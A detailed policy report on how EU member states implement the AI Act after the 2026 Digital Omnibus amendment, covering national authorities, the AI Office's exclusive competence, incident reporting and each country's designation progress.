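# How EU member states implement the AI Act, and what this means for AI safety policy

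## What does the AI Act leave for member states to do?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, the body in which national governments vote on EU law, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 they amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed some rules and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, a larger role in supervision. The 27 member states are still responsible for much of the everyday work.

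The Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever that company has its seat. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, private hobby use, or research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions.

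### Why a directly binding law needs national laws

EU lawmakers make binding general rules mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly and uniformly in every member state, as the European Commission explains in *Types of EU law*. A directive sets a result and leaves each country to achieve it through its own law, generally within two years. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives the example of a regulation that ended roaming charges for travellers across the EU.

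The AI Act is a regulation, so a recruitment firm in Porto and one in Tallinn owe the same duties from the same day, whatever their parliaments have done. But a regulation may still require new national legislation and work by national regulators, as the European Commission notes in *Implementing EU law*, and the AI Act requires plenty of both. It leaves each country to decide, through an implementing law, which office receives complaints, who pays that office's inspectors, and whether the office can fine a company itself or has to ask a court.

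When a country is late with its AI Act law, companies there still have the new duties, but there may be no national authority with clear power to enforce them. Under a directive, they would mostly carry on with the old rules until the country passed its law. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against the government and, if that fails, take the case to the Court of Justice and ask for financial sanctions.

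### What the Act regulates

The rules for an AI system depend mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists four levels of risk, from banned practices to the many systems that pose little or no risk.

The Act bans nine practices. An employer may not use software that reads workers' emotions from their faces, for example, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks it by offering a system meant for this purpose, or a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The legality of an ordinary image generator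 therefore depends partly on how good its safeguards are. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, output filters and abuse detection among the measures that could count.

High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. An AI system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring or policing. Software that ranks job applicants' CVs is the standard example. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check. AI in a surgical robot is an example. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, and show before sale that the system meets the requirements. A provider can exempt a system from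 the Annex III category if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must then write down its reasoning and register the system, and a national authority can ask to see the assessment.

Transparency duties apply to AI that people might mistake for a human or for authentic content. A phone company's customer-service chatbot has to be identified as a machine, anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose that it is fake, and the output of generative systems has to be marked as artificial.

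The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems, because it treats a model as a component of a system. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Tristan Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, names OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Providers of these models have separate duties, and if a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it and assess its risks. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it.

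All of these categories distinguish between providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system in its professional work. If a software house sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the software house is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Most of the heavy duties fall on the provider, but the roles can shift. A company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

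### The national task list

Kai Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, went through the Act's original text article by article and counted 88 responsibilities for the national level. Of these, 18 concern setting up the governance system, 7 national laws and secondary legislation, 55 enforcement, and 8 later evaluation. The count predates the 2026 amendment. Many of the responsibilities are minor, such as receiving or registering a notification, but six tasks matter most.

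Each country must name at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems already on the market. According to Marcelin, this authority can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. It can be any public entity that acts independently and impartially. In practice, a country usually has several. Financial supervisors oversee AI in banks and insurers unless the government chooses otherwise, and the Act calls for the data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions, to oversee AI used in policing, migration and the courts, according to Zenner's list.

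Each country must also name a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent organisations that test AI systems. Once the authority has told the Commission and the other member states about an organisation, that organisation becomes a notified body and can certify high-risk systems before they are sold. This matters a good deal for medical devices but little for hiring software. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body; for the rest, providers assess their own products. The market surveillance authority may well be the first outsider with legal power to inspect the documentation for a CV-ranking tool or a credit-scoring system.

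In each member state, one of the market surveillance authorities has to serve as the single point of contact. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, whose page *Single Point of Contact* describes the role as the central contact for the AI Office and for the competent authorities of other member states. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and, since August 2026, certain AI systems. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision has to send its request through the single point of contact.

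Staffing an authority is harder for a government than naming one. The European Commission's current text of *Article 70* requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, but sets no minimum number. Governments had to report on their authorities' funding and staffing by 2 August 2025, and must do so again every two years.

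Member states also had to publish a list of existing bodies that enforce fundamental rights under other laws, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. The European Commission's *Article 77* page still gives the deadline as 2 November 2024. Article 77 gives these bodies access to AI Act documentation where they need it for their work. Being listed doesn't give a body a new mandate. The Austrian government explains in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* that its supervisory powers must already come from national legislation. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system breached somebody's rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

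The 2026 amendment changed how equality bodies get those documents. Under the original text, an equality body could request them itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must ask that authority, which has to obtain them from the company where necessary and without undue delay. The right also became broader, because it is no longer limited to the high-risk uses in Annex III. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026), a website that tracks the law, many member states had not fully settled their market surveillance authorities by June 2026, although all had listed their fundamental-rights authorities. In a country without a market surveillance authority, an equality body has nobody to send its request to and must rely on any powers other laws give it.

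Member states also set the rules on penalties, within ceilings fixed by the Act and reproduced, as amended, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A forbidden practice can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of high-risk and transparency duties, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%, and for misleading an authority it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000 for a forbidden practice. National law must set the procedure, provide for warnings and other milder measures, and determine whether an authority or a court imposes the fine. Each country also decides whether and how far its own public bodies can be fined, which matters because police forces and benefit offices are among the deployers whose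 mistakes can do the most damage.

The last of the six tasks is to open a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a provider develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before release. Countries may run one jointly.

Besides these duties, the Act leaves member states a few choices. The most sensitive is whether police may use live facial recognition in public places. The Act forbids this by default, and a country that wants to allow it within the Act's narrow exceptions needs a national law.

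### The calendar

The rules start in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the original dates from Zenner.

| Date | What applies | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities and setting penalties | None |
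| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | New ban; four extra months for older systems to start marking |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox working for each country | Was 2 August 2026 |
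| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III | Was 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I | Was 2 August 2027 |

As of December 2026, national authorities are responsible for enforcing the prohibitions and the transparency duties, except where the AI Office has taken over. The high-risk rules, which make up most of what national authorities will eventually supervise, will not apply for at least another year.

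### Why the high-risk rules moved

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Annex III rules would have started to apply six days later.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for postponing the rules. The first was the lack of technical standards and guidance. Harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, turn general requirements such as accuracy or robustness into something an engineer can test. Providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Without standards, each provider has to work out alone what the law requires, and authorities in different countries may later disagree with its interpretation. The second reason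 was the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". The lawmakers argued that these delays put the start of the rules at risk and could raise costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

How much these reasons matter depends on the product. A maker of surgical robots needs a notified body, which a notifying authority must first designate, so a late government is a real obstacle for that company. A provider of CV-ranking software assesses its own product, so it can comply with no authority in place, and mainly lacks the standard. For most of Annex III, the late authorities would have been more of an obstacle to enforcing the rules in August 2026 than to following them.

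The second reason is awkward because the Council, which cited the delay in naming authorities as a ground for postponement, includes the governments responsible for it. Governments had promised to name their authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list showed single points of contact for eight of the 27 countries. The governments did not extend their own deadline. It is still 2 August 2025 in the amended Article 70, so a country without authorities today is more than a year late. The high-risk rules will also apply from their new dates whether or not the standards are ready.

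Postponement also increases the number of exempt systems, because high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specified that if a provider has lawfully sold a single unit before the date, it may go on selling units of the same type and model without new obligations. The sixteen-month delay for Annex III therefore extends the exemption to another sixteen months of new products. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its provider does not change the design significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How much the exemption matters depends on how often AI products change. Software vendors update their products constantly, and a vendor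 that replaces the underlying model every few months may find it hard to argue that nothing significant has changed.

### Two meanings of safety

People who discuss the AI Act use the word "safety" for two rather different concerns, and different institutions handle them.

In product law, a safe system is one that doesn't injure its users or treat them unlawfully. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency among the risks behind the high-risk rules. The typical victim is an identifiable person, such as a patient whom a diagnostic tool misdiagnoses or an applicant whom a ranking tool rejects because of her age. National authorities do most of the work of enforcing these rules. It resembles their existing work on toys, lifts and personal data, and it depends on local knowledge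 of hospitals, employers and police forces.

AI researchers more often mean severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. The Act addresses these dangers mainly through its rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Only the Commission can enforce those rules, so a national authority cannot enforce them even against a developer in its own country. This report uses "AI safety policy" to cover both concerns, but a government's legal position is quite different in each.

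National and EU responsibilities are not cleanly separated. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths and the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which an advanced model could cause as easily as a faulty component could. National authorities also supervise AI safety components in critical infrastructure, even when one company has built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If such a system fails in a power grid, a national authority investigates the system, but the European Commission has the power to enforce the rules on the model if the fault lies there.

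## Which AI systems does Brussels supervise, and which do national authorities?

Who supervises an AI product depends mainly on whether the company that built it also built the general-purpose model inside it. Where the company is based hardly matters. If Mistral, a French company, builds a chatbot on its own model, the Commission in Brussels supervises the chatbot. If a French software company licenses the same model for a tool that summarises contracts, a French authority supervises the tool.

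### Models

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises that power. The Office is also responsible for the codes of practice and guidelines that shape how companies apply the rules for these models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Companies that build on someone else's model have their own route for complaining to Brussels. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a form, dated 31 July 2026, for reporting a model provider, for example for withholding technical documentation. The company must give its name, and the model provider can see the file when it defends itself. A small firm that depends on a lab's model will therefore probably hesitate to complain.

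### Systems

The original Act was less clear about AI systems. Its 2024 wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The wording did not make these powers exclusive, so a national authority could argue that it was responsible too.

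The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes that doubt. It amends Article 75(1) to make the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems. This has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

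The systems Brussels supervises include those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another provider in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group). A lab therefore can't move supervision of its chatbot to a national authority by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

The other group consists of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because they reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. PPC Land lists Facebook, YouTube, Amazon's store, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google Search among them. The AI Office supervises systems in this group regardless of whose model they use, and it supervises even a small supplier if a platform has integrated that supplier's system. The meaning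 of "integrated" is less clear. TikTok's recommendation feed is plainly part of the platform, but a hiring product that LinkedIn sells to employers under a separate contract might not be.

The recitals (explanatory preamble) of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justify this second group by the platforms' reach and the Commission's existing role in policing them. The AI Office is to start from the risk assessments and audits that platforms already produce under the Digital Services Act. But officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, which reduces the practical benefit of having one institution enforce both.

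### What stays national

Article 75(1) contains four exceptions. They apply only to systems built on the same provider's model, and not to systems on the large platforms. National authorities keep:

- systems related to products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as a safety component in a power grid;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
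- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges research the law.

The exception for police, border authorities and banks is narrower than it seems because it depends on who provides the system, not on what the system is for, as the other exceptions do. Hardly any police force trains its own general-purpose model, and national authorities would supervise tools that a force builds without one even if the exception didn't exist. If a lab sells the police an analysis tool built on the lab's own model, the lab is the provider, and on a literal reading the AI Office supervises the tool.

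The exception is also poorly drafted. It applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which is about financial services. Read literally, this condition would exclude police and border authorities from an exception meant to cover them. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* applies the condition only to financial institutions, which is surely what the lawmakers meant. The AI Office's online complaint tool doesn't clarify this, because its list of exceptions omits police, border authorities and banks altogether, as PPC Land noticed. The tool also excludes all of point 8 of Annex III, which covers both systems for the courts and systems meant to influence elections, although the law exempts only the courts.

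A further limit matters more in practice. The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. Every other business or public body that uses such a system stays under national supervision. (The EU's own institutions answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor.)

### Five cases

In each of the cases below, the Commission supervises any general-purpose model involved. The table covers the AI system built on it.

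| Case | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's own chatbot | AI Office | National authority, unless the lab itself is the deployer |
| A medical device that uses a licensed model | National authority | National authority |
| A bank's own credit-scoring tool | National authority, normally the financial supervisor | The same authority, since the bank is both |
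| A lab's recruitment assistant, used by an employer | AI Office | National authority |
| A fine-tuned open-weight model, sold as a finished system | Usually a national authority, sometimes the AI Office | National authority |

**A lab's own chatbot** falls under the AI Office, which checks whether the chatbot identifies itself as a machine, whether the lab marks synthetic output, and whether its safeguards against non-consensual intimate images are adequate. A travel agency that puts the chatbot on its website answers to its national authority for its own duties. National data protection authorities keep their powers over how the lab handles personal data, because the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in place.

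Article 75(1) has no rule for a product that runs on several models, such as an office assistant that sends simple requests to its maker's own model and difficult ones to a model licensed from a competitor. It also has no rule for a product that changes models. If a vendor replaced a licensed model with its own, supervision of the product would move immediately from a national authority to the AI Office, possibly in the middle of an investigation.

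A national authority supervises a medical device that uses a licensed model, for two independent reasons: the model and the device come from different companies, and medical devices fall under the Annex I exception. Because of the exception, a national authority would supervise software for reading X-rays even if a lab built it on its own model. The exception covers systems "related to" regulated products, and it is unclear how far that phrase extends. A lab's general voice assistant inside a toy is in some sense related to the toy, which could put it under a national authority, while the same assistant on a phone comes under the AI Office. It isn't obvious that lawmakers wanted to split supervision of the assistant this way.

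National authorities supervise **a bank's own credit-scoring tool**, however the bank builds it. Most such tools use statistical models that can only score credit, so Article 75(1) does not apply. It also does not apply if the bank builds the tool on a licensed language model, because the model and the tool then have different providers. If the bank has trained its own general-purpose model, the exception for financial institutions applies. The AI Office has a role only if the bank buys a finished scoring tool from a lab that built it on the lab's own model. The AI Office then supervises the lab, and the national supervisor looks at how the bank uses the tool.

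Dividing the work this way makes it harder to know where to complain about a lab's AI recruitment assistant. From December 2027, the lab will have to design the assistant so that a person can oversee it, and the employer will have to assign a competent person to do so. If the assistant rejects every applicant over 55, the cause could be the lab's training data, which is a matter for the AI Office, or a recruiter who never checked the rankings, which is a matter for the national authority. A rejected applicant can't tell which, and if she complains to the AI Office, it may forward her complaint to a national authority only with her consent.

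Who supervises the system also depends on how the lab marketed it. If the lab marketed a general chatbot and the employer turned it into a hiring tool, the employer counts as the system's provider. The model and the system then have different providers, so the national authority supervises the whole system.

**The firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model** is the most uncertain case. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and fine-tuning means training it further on new data. The firm is clearly the provider of the finished system, but it is unclear whether it is also the provider of the model. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* depends on who "develops" a model, but doesn't specify how much retraining counts as developing a new one.

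The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offered a rough threshold, under which a firm becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few firms use nearly that much, so national authorities would still supervise a typical company that adapts an open model for legal research. A firm above the threshold would have developed both the model and the system, so the AI Office would supervise it instead. The firm may not be able to tell whether it exceeds the threshold, since developers often don't publish how much computing power they used, and a national authority would have even less information.

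### How the two levels work together

Suppose the Belgian authority suspects that the lab's recruitment assistant breaks the law. It cannot take enforcement action against the lab, but under Article 75(2a) it can ask the AI Office, through Belgium's single point of contact, to look into the matter. The request must name the lab, describe the facts, identify the rules it may have broken and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion.

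The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. In its reply, the Office only has to say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it opens a case, it must keep the single point of contact informed of major developments, but the investigation has no deadline. If it declines, Article 75 provides no way to challenge the decision.

Article 75a(2) also contains a looser version of the same right. An authority that merely "has reason to suspect" a breach may send a request, and the provision doesn't mention a single point of contact or a deadline. Under the recitals, the four-month deadline applies to requests sent through the single point of contact. A country that hasn't named one can therefore presumably still send Brussels a request, but it can't insist on an answer by a given date.

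A national authority investigating a high-risk system within its remit may be unable to get the information it needs about the model inside. It can then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant. This procedure is set out in the original Article 75(3), which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces and the amendment did not change. For the X-ray software, such a request may be the only way to find out whether a fault lies in the device or the model.

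The AI Office also depends on national authorities because it has no police. Its officials may enter a company's business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but they must first inform the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based. Article 75(1b) obliges national authorities to help, if necessary with the police when a company obstructs an inspection. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that EU-wide enforcement still needs national authorities wherever it involves coercion on national territory.

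National courts have a limited role in the AI Office's inspections. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

Before the AI Office bans, restricts or recalls a system in a national market, Article 75(1d) requires it to notify the authority for that market. The authority gets a warning and no veto. (Disagreements between two national authorities follow a different procedure.)

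### Who hears about serious incidents

When a high-risk system causes a death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights, Article 73 normally requires its provider to report the incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider usually has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

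Under Article 75(1a), providers of systems supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to that office instead. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Suppose an American lab has its representative in Ireland and its recruitment assistant systematically excludes disabled applicants in Poland. The lab reports the problem to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) does not require anyone to tell the Polish authority, which supervises the employers using the assistant. The Polish authority may still hear from one of those employers, because deployers must also report serious incidents, but only if an employer notices the problem. This looks like an oversight, and the AI Office could correct it by also informing the country where the incident occurred.

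Reports about failures in critical infrastructure still go to national authorities, because of the exception for those systems.

The rules in Article 73 on reporting serious incidents have little practical effect yet. They have applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. On the natural reading, no provider has to report an incident under Article 73 before then, and the exemption for older systems will delay some reports further. Providers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

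Once the duty takes effect, some incidents will be hard to attribute. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Harm may result from how a model, an outside tool and the setting where a company deployed them interact, and each party may hold only part of the evidence. A provider has to investigate an incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirement that a system provider report its findings, so an authority may know that something went wrong without learning why.

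### How the law changed during negotiations

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems on large platforms and systems built on a model from the same provider. The European Parliamentary Research Service called this a further centralisation of enforcement. Negotiators kept the main idea but widened the AI Office's role in some respects and narrowed it in others. The European Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

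They widened the AI Office's remit to cover companies in the same corporate group, but also left more to national authorities. In February 2026, the Netherlands was still worried about exclusive EU supervision of AI in policing and the courts, according to Finland's comments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects comments from 21 governments. The final text exempts the courts and, at least in part, the police from such supervision.

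The AI Office's powers also moved into the Act itself. The Commission had proposed to define them later in an implementing act, a more detailed rule that it adopts under an existing law. Articles 75a to 75d now set out what the AI Office may inspect, how it can make a company's promises binding, and how it may punish breaches. Besides ordinary fines, it can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply. Companies and national authorities gain from having these powers in the Act, because the Commission can't change them on its own, though Germany had doubted that all of this needed to be there.

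Some procedural details are still missing. The Commission was consulting on a draft of them in November 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, broadly supported the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

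Spain won a smaller change, to the independent checks that a few high-risk systems need before sale. The Commission wanted to carry out these checks itself for systems under the AI Office, with the option of using notified bodies. Spain objected that the Commission would then certify the same systems it was supposed to supervise. Under the final Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the checks, but the Commission must give the work to notified bodies.

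### Should Brussels have this job?

The argument for centralising is strongest for chatbots. A lab's chatbot is the same product in every member state, and most of its behaviour comes from a model that the Commission supervises anyway. If 27 authorities investigated it, they would need the same documents and specialists, and could reach different conclusions. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Brussels and the member states are already competing for the same small pool of experts. Centralising also protects people in countries that have no working authority yet, since the AI Office can act against a provider there without waiting for the national government.

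The objections from national governments are partly about control. Austria strongly opposed a rule that overrides the supervisory structures each country has chosen. But several objections concern how well the system will work. Austria wanted the AI Office to meet the same independence and resource requirements as national authorities. The final law promises the Office "adequate resources" but omits the sentence Austria proposed. The omission matters because the Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the home countries of the largest labs and wants to attract AI investment. A national regulator can face similar pressure from its government, but the Act at least requires it to be independent.

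Sweden feared that requests for help from Brussels could take up a lot of a national authority's time, and wanted a right to refuse them under defined conditions. Article 75(1b) contains no such right. Ireland asked how a national authority could remain independent while investigating on the AI Office's behalf. Under the final wording, the authority "may" carry out such an investigation, which seems to leave it free to decline. The AI Office can borrow national investigators only if their authority agrees.

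The case for centralising is weaker for tools such as the recruitment assistant, where harm depends on local employers and local labour law as much as on the model. The national authority knows the workplace, but the law gives the AI Office the power to demand changes to the product. How much this split matters will depend on the AI Office's capacity, and Gardhouse and colleagues think it is probably understaffed. If the AI Office turns down a request because it is too busy, the national authority can still tell employers how to use the tool, but no other AI Act authority can order the lab to fix it.

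## How far have member states got?

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to a Future of Life Institute tracker. Another twelve had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities named. The remaining six had named neither.

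In June, Germany's bill still had to pass the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the association of German testing companies, reports that the bill has now passed the Bundesrat. The law gives both roles to the Bundesnetzagentur, which brings the total to at least ten. The total may well be higher, because several other countries had bills under way in June and Poland's had already passed the lower house.

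The table shows where each country stood in mid-June 2026, updated for Germany. A dash means there was no known bill.

| Country | Law, bill or other step | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Designation of one authority for all roles | Complete | By June 2026 |
| Denmark | Law No. 467; a second bill on supervision | First in force, second lapsed | August 2025; March 2026 |
| Finland | Law 1377/2025 | In force | January 2026 |
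| Germany | AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act | Cleared the Bundesrat | After mid-June 2026 |
| Hungary | Government Decree 344/2025 | Authorities named | 2025 |
| Ireland | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 | Authorities named; central AI office planned for August 2026 | 2025 |
| Italy | Law 132/2025 | In force | October 2025 |
| Lithuania | Designation of two authorities | Complete | By June 2026 |
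| Malta | Designation of two authorities | Complete | By June 2026 |
| Slovenia | National implementing law | In force | November 2025 |
| Czech Republic | Bill | Proposed | By June 2026 |
| France | Bill | Proposed | By June 2026 |
| Latvia | Ministry report | Recommendations only | By June 2026 |
| Luxembourg | Bill | Pending | Since December 2024 |
| Netherlands | Draft law | Published | April 2026 |
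| Poland | Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems | Passed lower house | 11 June 2026 |
| Portugal | Announcement by a state secretary | No notifying authority yet | September 2025 |
| Romania | Government memorandum | Proposed | March 2026 |
| Slovakia | Draft law | Proposed | By June 2026 |
| Spain | Supervisory agency; draft law | Agency exists, notifying authority only proposed | 2023; by June 2026 |
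| Sweden | Government proposal | Proposed | By June 2026 |
| Austria | AI service desk | No authority appointed | June 2026 |
| Belgium | Coalition agreement earmarking the telecoms regulator | No authority appointed | June 2026 |
| Greece | Draft law expected | No authority appointed | June 2026 |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia | – | No authority appointed | June 2026 |

### Why the counts disagree

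Anyone who looks up these numbers will find several that seem to contradict each other. Mostly they count different things.

The lowest official figure comes from the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which lists single points of contact. In April 2026 it listed the same eight countries as in March: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had an asterisk because their national decisions were not yet final.

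That list leaves out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which had all named a contact point by June. It also includes Latvia, although the tracker records only a ministry report recommending one there. Adding the four missing countries and Germany, where the Bundesnetzagentur already presents itself as the contact point, gives 13 countries with at least a provisional contact.

In April 2026, the research firm Cullen International found that only three of the 19 countries it covers (Denmark, Finland and Italy) had a national AI law, while nine more had proposals. Ireland, which it also covers, is not among the three, presumably because its government named the authorities through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation.

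*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), from Ireland's ADAPT research centre, is the most optimistic recent survey. It maps 72 bodies across the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and gives Bulgaria as the only example of a member state whose arrangements were still undefined. The survey dates from 1 September, so some countries may have made appointments over the summer, but its test also seems looser. It lists Austria as having a central authority because of the service desk, which had no supervisory role in June. Its total of 41 market surveillance authorities also seems low, given that Ireland alone named 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025). The survey is probably best read as a map of the main bodies, including some that governments have picked but not yet appointed.

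Cabas Arráiz explains the gaps in the Commission's list well. Formal notification takes time, so the list lags behind national law. Slovenia, for example, still had its asterisk in April, five months after its law took effect.

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives the most favourable account, maintaining that every member state complied with the duty to notify its authorities. The figure of 2,000 makes sense only if it includes the authorities that already inspect toys, machines and medical devices, many of which are regional. The AI Act leaves AI in such products to these authorities by default. This default doesn't help someone with a complaint about a hiring tool, because governments have to choose an authority for those tools.

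All 27 countries have listed their fundamental-rights authorities, which is the easiest of these jobs and the only one they have all finished. Two countries had still not done so in May 2025, six months after the deadline (Kroet, 2025, *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*). Hungary and Latvia each listed one body, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each listed 20.

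A tracker run by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, avoids most of the confusion. Pliauškaitė and the tracker's other contributors separate authorities that a country has officially designated from those it has only identified in a bill or other formal communication, and from those it has not identified at all. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study from just before the 2025 deadline, surveyed announced, proposed and designated authorities together. That was reasonable when so few were final, but a reader who skips the method section could greatly overestimate how many had been designated.

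### The Danish gap

Even a correct count of designated authorities can be misleading, as Denmark shows. Denmark was one of the earliest countries to act. Its law took effect on the day of the deadline and named the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration. The Future of Life Institute rates Denmark as complete.

When the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, Denmark had nobody to supervise them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a news agency report in a Danish daily, quotes the digitalisation ministry as saying that work on naming supervisory authorities was still under way. The previous government's bill to set up the supervision had lapsed with the general election in March. The ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the parliamentary year that began in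 October.

The two accounts are compatible. When the 2025 law took effect, the prohibitions were the only substantive rules on AI systems that applied, and the law most likely gave its authorities powers over those and left later duties to a second law. On that reading Denmark could act against an employer who scans workers' faces for emotions, but not against a company whose chatbot poses as a human or a publisher who passes off a deepfake as real. (The AI Office can still act against a lab over the lab's own chatbot.)

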